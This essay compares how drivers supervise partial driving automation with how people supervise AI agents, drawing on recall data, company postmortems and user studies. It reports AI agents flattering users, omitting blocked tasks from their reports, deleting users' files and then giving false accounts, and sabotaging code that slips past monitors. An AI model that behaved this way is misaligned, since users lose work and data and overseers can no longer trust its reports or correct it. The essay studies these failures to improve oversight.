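The recall followed an investigation summarised in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The agency reviewed 956 crashes and excluded about half, for reasons such as Autopilot being off or the data being insufficient, which left 467. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car ran off the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 it ran off a slippery road. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak to justify the confidence it inspired.

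NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of Tesla's remedy:

- **Switching on and off.** Drivers could choose a setting that turned on steering and speed control with a single pull. With this setting, overriding the steering by accident turned both off, so the car slowed noticeably.
- **Roads other than highways.** The car demanded more attention when approaching traffic controls.
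- **The first moments.** It monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on.
- **Suspension.** Drivers who repeatedly failed the attention checks lost Autopilot for a week.
- **Warnings.** The Model 3 and Model Y showed larger warnings, higher on the screen.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, to find out whether this had worked. The agency had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed accidental steering overrides, so all three types had continued. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

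Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy". The tests and the optional setting give that criticism some support. The 20 crashes show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but we can't tell from them whether it helped, because NHTSA didn't say how far the updated cars had driven. There could have been 20 crashes even if the crash rate per mile had halved.

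NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing figures, including weekly mileage with and without the new software and counts of hands-on-wheel warnings going back to January 2021. Those figures would allow a comparison of crashes and warnings before and after the update across about two million cars, but they wouldn't measure trust. The warnings would be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean stricter checks or less attentive drivers.

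NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, as remedied. This shows only that those cars have the software, not whether drivers behave differently, which was the concern behind the recall. The same figure for a faulty brake hose would mean the problem was nearly fixed.

Owners would also have had trouble keeping track of the changes. After the recall, Tesla adjusted the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation. It also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and at turn lanes. NHTSA thought these updates might have belonged in the recall.

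### Two faults that users reported

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot flattering them and praising bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, and published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

In that explanation, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked useful, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seemed to have weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the results of automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

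So users in the trial seemed to like a version that OpenAI withdrew within days. If trust works the same way, it could rise after an update that makes a model worse, especially if the fault is that the model agrees with people too much. The public complaints show that many users noticed the problem, but neither the complaints nor the trial measured how much the same people trusted ChatGPT before and after the update.

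Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, from September 2025, describes faults that were harder to identify than GPT-4o's flattery, which was visible in a single reply. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different purpose. The error affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more bugs appeared in late August, one of which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

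Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests didn't show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic fixed the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began.

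About 30% of people using Claude Code during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so one developer could get poor results all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. The model's name was still Claude Sonnet 4, so a supervisor who re-tests only when the version number changes would have missed the problem.

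Anthropic measured how many requests the faults affected, but not whether users trusted Claude less or checked its work more. Users who complained had noticed something wrong, but others may have accepted the worse answers without complaining.

### Better conduct, less complete reports

Some updates improve an agent's behaviour but make the agent harder to supervise. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

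Suppose the developer asks an agent to update the shop's discounts, but the file with the holiday rules is missing. He can find the file if the agent tells him, but if it updates the other discounts and reports that it has finished, he may not learn about the missing rules until a customer notices the problem in December.

The omissions can also make the new version look better than it is. In an invented example, an agent meets an obstacle in 10 of every 100 tasks. The old version mentions eight of them and the new version six. The developer sees fewer reports of trouble and may conclude that the agent now copes better, even though the number of unreported obstacles has doubled from two to four. This resembles the incompatible update in Bansal and colleagues' game, except that here the agent's report has become less reliable. A developer who had learned to assume there was no problem unless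 the agent mentioned one would now be wrong more often.

OpenAI said that it substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Developers who use the same model through other software may not benefit from those instructions. The two tests don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. OpenAI measured the models' behaviour, not whether users noticed the change or trusted the agent differently.

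An earlier release was similarly mixed. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was much less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. But the company was investigating a trend that might make the model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring it. Users who relied on that reasoning might have found the agent safer but harder to monitor.

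### Replaying old tasks

Supervisors could adjust their trust faster if they knew when a system had changed and could test it safely. Agent users have some advantages over drivers in this, but they are no better informed about changes.

| | Cars | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An update may arrive over the air or at a routine service | A new model usually has a new name, but its behaviour can change under the old one |
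| Release notes | They may describe a new feature without showing where the car now fails | They range from too little, as with GPT-4o, to specific warnings, as with GPT-6.2 |
| Choice of version | A driver can stop using a bad release, but often has to wait for the next one | Developers with direct access can often keep a dated version for a time, while app users may be moved automatically |
| Re-testing | Traffic and weather vary, and a failure can injure someone | A developer can repeat a task from the same starting files in an isolated copy |

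Staying on a dated version of a model gives developers time to test its replacement, but it doesn't protect them from server faults like Anthropic's. The software around the model can change too, as when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

Being able to repeat a task exactly is the bigger advantage. The developer could save 20 finished tasks with their original files and run them again after each update. He already knows what the right results look like, and he can add any silent errors found since. Hidden errors are therefore easier to spot than in new work, where he has nothing to compare the result with.

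Twenty random tasks would have a 64% chance of exposing a fault that affects one task in 20, but only a 4% chance of exposing one that affects one in 480. For rare, expensive faults, he would do better to write specific tests, such as applying the same discount code twice. Agents can also give different results on the same task, so he should run important tasks several times.

He should include some of the work he no longer checks, since new errors there would do the most damage. He could test for the change in GPT-6.2 by removing a file that one of the tasks needs and seeing whether the agent mentions that it's missing.

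## How far the comparison holds

Agent users have several advantages over drivers, including being able to repeat a task in an isolated copy, but they also have some disadvantages.

| Feature | Driver with partial automation | User of an AI agent | Effect on agent supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Often a second or two | Hours or days for finished work, but seconds for some live actions | Easier, unless deadlines or volume use up the time |
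| Chance to undo | Can correct a drift but not a crash | Can restore saved code but not recall an email | Easier for most code, but not for emails, payments or leaks |
| Who bears the harm | The driver, passengers and other road users | Mostly customers, colleagues and employers | Harder, because carelessness costs the user less |
| Skill relative to the system | Most drivers can do the task themselves | Users may be unable to do the task or judge the result | Harder |
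| Variety of tasks | One task in changing conditions | Many different tasks | Harder |
| Systems watched at once | One | Often several | Harder |
| Whether the system explains itself | Icons and sounds, with few reasons | Plans, reasons and reports, some of them wrong | Slightly easier |
| Whether anyone monitors the supervisor | Sensors check the hands or eyes | Usually nobody during a run, sometimes a colleague afterwards | Harder |

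Supervising agents is harder than supervising partial driving automation on five of the eight features, but the features don't all matter equally. Having time to respond and being able to undo mistakes largely determine whether a lapse of attention does lasting damage. A user who has both can supervise fairly poorly without serious consequences.

### Where agent users are worse off

A driver who stops watching risks her own life, which gives her a stronger selfish reason to stay careful than a developer has when his agent might overcharge customers. This difference may be smaller than it seems, since drivers in the field trials used their phones despite the danger.

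The difference in skill is probably more important. A Level 2 driver can steer round the next bend herself, but agent users often hand over work they couldn't do themselves. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that with an unfamiliar library "I usually will have to trust the model". Another had delivered a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said they "looked legit".

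The variety of an agent's tasks makes it harder to learn where it fails. A driver can discover over a few weeks that her car handles one junction badly, but a developer's agent may write database queries in the morning and customer emails in the afternoon. A good record with queries is weak evidence that it will write good emails.

Agents explain themselves more than cars do, but users have to read and check the explanations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed small but important errors in a long record of an agent's steps. One person interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and was just as confident in those cases.

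Cars check whether drivers are paying attention, even if only by detecting a nudge of the wheel. On software teams, a colleague who reviews the code that a developer and an agent produce may provide a similar check. But the developer and the reviewer may each be relying on the other. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of the survey respondents who had reviewed code before AI-assisted writing and answered the question, 49% said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee complained that authors pushed out whatever the agent produced and expected other people to be the "checks and balances".

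### Seconds, hours and deadlines

In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner contrasts pilots with drivers. If an autopilot goes wrong at cruising altitude, the crew usually has several minutes to respond, and they can use checklists and help each other. When something appears in front of a car, "you have one second". A developer reviewing a pull request is better off than either, because the code normally has no effect until someone merges it, so there is time to stop, run more tests or ask a colleague.

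A developer supervising a coding agent has enough time that he doesn't have to watch it constantly. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and asked them to draw how they supervised. The researchers compared the drawings with a classic model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. That model includes checking results as part of monitoring, but the developers treated review as a separate stage. They also described a "Wait" stage, when they left the agent running and did other work or, in one case, watched YouTube. A Level 2 driver who watches YouTube is no longer supervising the car, but a developer can watch it and still supervise well, provided that he reviews the work later and the agent can't do lasting damage in the meantime.

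Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees also rarely watched agents live. They mostly supervised by setting limits and agreeing a plan before a run, or by reviewing the result afterwards. The researchers suggest this was practical because the tasks were small, so the agent finished soon and left less to review. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and developers who now give agents longer jobs may find it harder to catch up on the work at the end.

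Some of an agent's live actions leave the user no more time to react than a driver has. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, eight of the 22 participants said they switched between the browsing agent's written plan and the web page, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

Even when no single decision is urgent, a reviewer may have too many to give any of them enough time. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), one participant estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. At that rate, two hours of uninterrupted work by an agent would take six to eight hours to review.

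Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that many reviewers are already short of time. The table shows how respondents who had reviewed code before AI-assisted writing compared their work then and now.

| Change | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |

One interviewee said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". The survey relied on people's memories, covered one company and had a response rate of 9%, so the percentages could be quite inaccurate. They are consistent with the records of the other company, where output doubled and reviewers had no more time for written comments.

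Deadlines can change how people check an AI's work as well as how long they spend on it. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes participants in hackathons, where teams build software to a tight deadline. Some preferred to take AI's code in small pieces that they could review, but under pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that examining every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", and began writing detailed specifications before the agent started. Time pressure may therefore sometimes move supervision to an earlier stage instead of removing it.

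There is little direct evidence that deadlines make people miss more of an agent's errors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises research linking time pressure to hasty code reviews and missed defects, but it concerns code review in general. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its discussion of time pressure on an experiment in pathology, and acknowledges that pathology differs from software review.

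*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment on urgency in which 37 students reviewed six bug fixes for a charting program. The researchers labelled each fix as high or low priority, and as the work of a senior or junior developer.

| | High priority | Low priority |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 449 seconds | 406 seconds |
| Fixes accepted | 56% | 50% |
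| Fixes judged correctly | 70% | 63% |

Only the difference in time was statistically significant. Students also rated the overall quality of high-priority fixes higher, although the researchers had controlled for code quality.

But students had ten minutes for every fix, whatever its priority label. The experiment suggests that people look longer at work that seems important when they have time, but it can't show what they do in a real emergency, when important work also has to be done quickly.

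Most students (68%) said that urgency hadn't affected whether they accepted a fix, and they may have been right. The quality ratings are less encouraging, because they suggest that urgency improved students' impression of the code. None of the fixes were attributed to an agent, so either effect could be larger or smaller for agents.

### What can be undone

Having hours to review an agent's work doesn't help if the damage is already permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports, of which 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack and 83 described weaknesses. Where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to fix and 31% were easy to fix.

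Some of the losses began with small mistakes. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the command line treats as the user's home directory, and deleted the whole directory. In another case, a user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing were wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the researchers could tell. That figure probably overstates how visible file damage is, because users can't report damage they haven't found.

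People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% also isn't the chance that a random mistake will be permanent. The reports are useful for learning what can go wrong, but less so for estimating how often it happens.

If the developer has saved his discount code in a version control system, which keeps earlier versions, he can restore it exactly. He can't recover edits he never saved there, and some of the partial losses in the reports were unsaved edits like these. Version control for his project also wouldn't protect files elsewhere on his computer, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project.

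Other actions are harder to reverse. If the agent emails the wrong offer to 4,000 customers, he can send a correction, but he can't unsend the first message. He may recover a mistaken payment if the recipient or the bank cooperates. He can replace a leaked password, but a thief who has already used it to copy data will still have the copies. Even restoring the discount code doesn't refund customers who were overcharged before he restored it.

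If an agent asks about an irreversible action only after taking it, the user has what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control". For irreversible actions, the agent user's position is much closer to the driver's, because a check is useful only before the action.

### Supervising several agents

Driving studies offer little guidance on supervising several systems at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran multiple coding agents, most commonly three at a time. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents added work, and one "couldn't even remember" what they had told Copilot in another session.

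These developers most consistently missed agents' questions and errors. Missing a question usually only delays the work, because the agent waits for an answer, whereas a car that needs its driver keeps moving. An agent that doesn't ask when it should is more dangerous, and someone watching two other agents is less likely to notice that it hasn't asked.

Running several agents can encourage shallow checks. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes and then needs five minutes of a developer's attention. The others can work while he checks one, so he can keep three agents going (10/5 + 1) without making any of them wait, and he checks 12 pieces of work an hour. If he cuts each check to two and a half minutes, he can run five agents and check 24 pieces an hour. This doubles his output, but he may also miss more errors, which his output figures won't show.

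Long and colleagues built a dashboard that showed which agents were working, finished or waiting for help, along with tools for planning and recording the work. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without this system. When they used it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised an average of one more agent at peak, and reported that keeping track took less effort. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A dashboard can show developers which agent needs help, but they still have to understand what that agent has done.

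### The case for a strong parallel

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. They start from the claim that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, so testing before release isn't enough. Reviewing finished work also misses some errors. People therefore have to supervise the agent while it runs, when they are also trying to do their own work.

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people in this position fall back on quick judgements and gradually lose the skills that supervision requires.

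They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers of AI systems may treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well. If tired users approve confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, training on those approvals could lead agents to produce more such summaries and plans, which would make careless approval even easier. A carmaker would have a similar problem if it treated every uncorrected mile as good driving, including miles when the driver wasn't paying attention.

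Some steps in this argument have more support than others. Approval fatigue fits both Anthropic's experiment with testers and the interviewee who "stopped caring" about permission requests. The claim about lost skills relies partly on self-reports and on research into other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The feedback loop is a hypothesis.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This is plausible, but people have already adapted to some extent. Park and colleagues found that developers were putting more effort into planning, passing some of the checking to other agents, and writing down recurring instructions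 for later tasks. It isn't clear how many errors these habits prevent.

### Checking afterwards, with software and in samples

The parallel is weaker when people don't have to supervise the agent while it works. A developer can let it finish in an isolated copy of the code and inspect the result the next morning. He will miss some silent errors, as Mitchell and colleagues would expect. But even an imperfect later check is a real advantage, because a driver can't inspect a journey before it happens.

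Software can do part of that check. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a system in which AI writes scientific code that must pass an automated gate and then a review by another model. The researchers planted 65 defects, and the two checks together stopped 64. The reviewing model caught 46 of the 47 that reached it, but it also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. Most of those rejections identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests.

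A colleague who rejected more than half of such changes would soon become unpopular. An agent can revise rejected code, which takes computing time but little human attention. Planted defects may be easier to recognise than natural ones, and neither the gate nor the model can account for a requirement that nobody has given them.

Software that only warns a person gives weaker protection. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. 56% accepted malicious code even with explicit warnings from a monitor. A check that blocks the change and sends it back to the agent doesn't depend on the user reading a warning.

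Using AI for reviewing doesn't necessarily help busy people keep up. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviewing and 68% thought it had made them faster. But people who used AI found it slightly harder to keep up than people who didn't, perhaps because those with the most to review were more likely to use it.

Checking samples is another option that drivers lack. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in random samples of AI-generated research work. This would help them estimate how many defects get past their reviewers, but it wouldn't stop many errors by itself.

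Suppose an agent makes errors in 10 of 100 tasks, and the developer has ten hours to check its work. If he spends six minutes on each task and catches 20% of the errors, he finds two and may think the error rate is 2%. If he instead picks ten tasks at random, spends an hour on each and catches 90% of their errors, he finds 0.9 errors on average, which suggests a rate of about 9%. The second method gives him a much better idea of how far to trust the agent, but it misses about nine errors instead of eight.

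One round of sampling may still miss every problem, so the user should combine the results of several rounds. Sampling makes most sense for work the user can still correct after discovering a problem. It helps less with payments, which are often hard to reverse, even if it gives a good estimate of how many went wrong.

### Which remedies carry over

Researchers have proposed many more remedies than they have tested on agent users.

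| Remedy | Tested on agent users? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing plans instead of steps | Yes, in short experiments, with mixed results | Users can approve plans without reading them |
| Planting errors to keep reviewers alert | Only to measure what people miss, not as a lasting remedy | Bursts of frequent targets helped people searching images |
| Rotating reviewers | No, only proposed | Continuous watching reduces vigilance |
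| Monitoring how people review | No, only proposed | Drivers learn to satisfy a car's attention checks |
| Limiting irreversible actions | Not with human reviewers | A system that holds back file changes worked in tests with agents |

Claude Code users reject plans much more often than permission prompts, but reviewing plans can also become a formality. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described reviewing plans only briefly. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect it later. One said that repeated confirmations had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

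Felder and colleagues then built a planning tool, Waypoint, that shows the agent's assumptions and lets users comment on or edit particular parts of a plan. Sixteen developers used both Waypoint and the ordinary plan modes in Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. They felt more in control, but reviewing took longer. This is promising for a remedy that resembles shared steering, though better comments may not reduce errors in the finished work. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, few people who could edit a flawed plan ended up with the right result.

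An agent also may not follow a good plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents often departed from their instructions, and poor plans led to worse results than no plan. Yet some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. Even an agent that follows its plan can get a detail wrong. The developer might approve a plan to accept each discount code once per order, and the agent might then write code that treats "SAVE10" and "save10" as different codes. He would need a test or a later review to catch that.

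Mitchell and colleagues propose hiding known errors in an agent's output. A missed error would trigger a break, a change of reviewer or more training. Anthropic's testers and the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues also faced planted errors, but in experiments designed to measure whether people noticed them. Nobody seems to have tested whether regularly planting errors keeps agent users alert for months.

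Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors and miss natural ones, or raise more false alarms, as people did in the image-search experiments. A company would also need a reliable way to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed, or the test itself could overcharge customers.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between work with and without AI, and sharing long periods of supervision. This might reduce tiredness, and doing some work without AI might preserve skills. A new reviewer would also be less used to approving a particular agent's work, but might not know that the payment code needs special care. If everyone already has twice as much to review, rotation redistributes that work without reducing it.

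A company could monitor its reviewers by looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior just to satisfy the measure. A developer who has to spend ten minutes on each review can leave the page open while he makes coffee, much as a driver can nudge the steering wheel to satisfy the car's attention monitor.

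Limiting irreversible actions is probably the most promising remedy, because it depends least on vigilance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and staged execution where possible. Cars have no equivalent of a draft, but the developer could have his agent write customer emails for him to send, and could require his approval for refunds over $50.

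*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports tests of a system that keeps an agent's file changes separate until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less often.

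Those tests don't show whether a person would notice the remaining three problems or accept everything at the end. Holding changes back also can't undo an agent having read a password, so the system requires the user's approval before the agent can open sensitive files. If these requests are rare, people may take them more seriously than if they saw dozens in an afternoon.

None of these remedies gives reviewers more time. Newman and colleagues' respondents found several strategies most helpful, including organisational support for reviewing and making authors check more before they ask for a review. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny. A company could test this by relaxing the targets for some randomly chosen teams and comparing how many planted defects they and the other teams catch.
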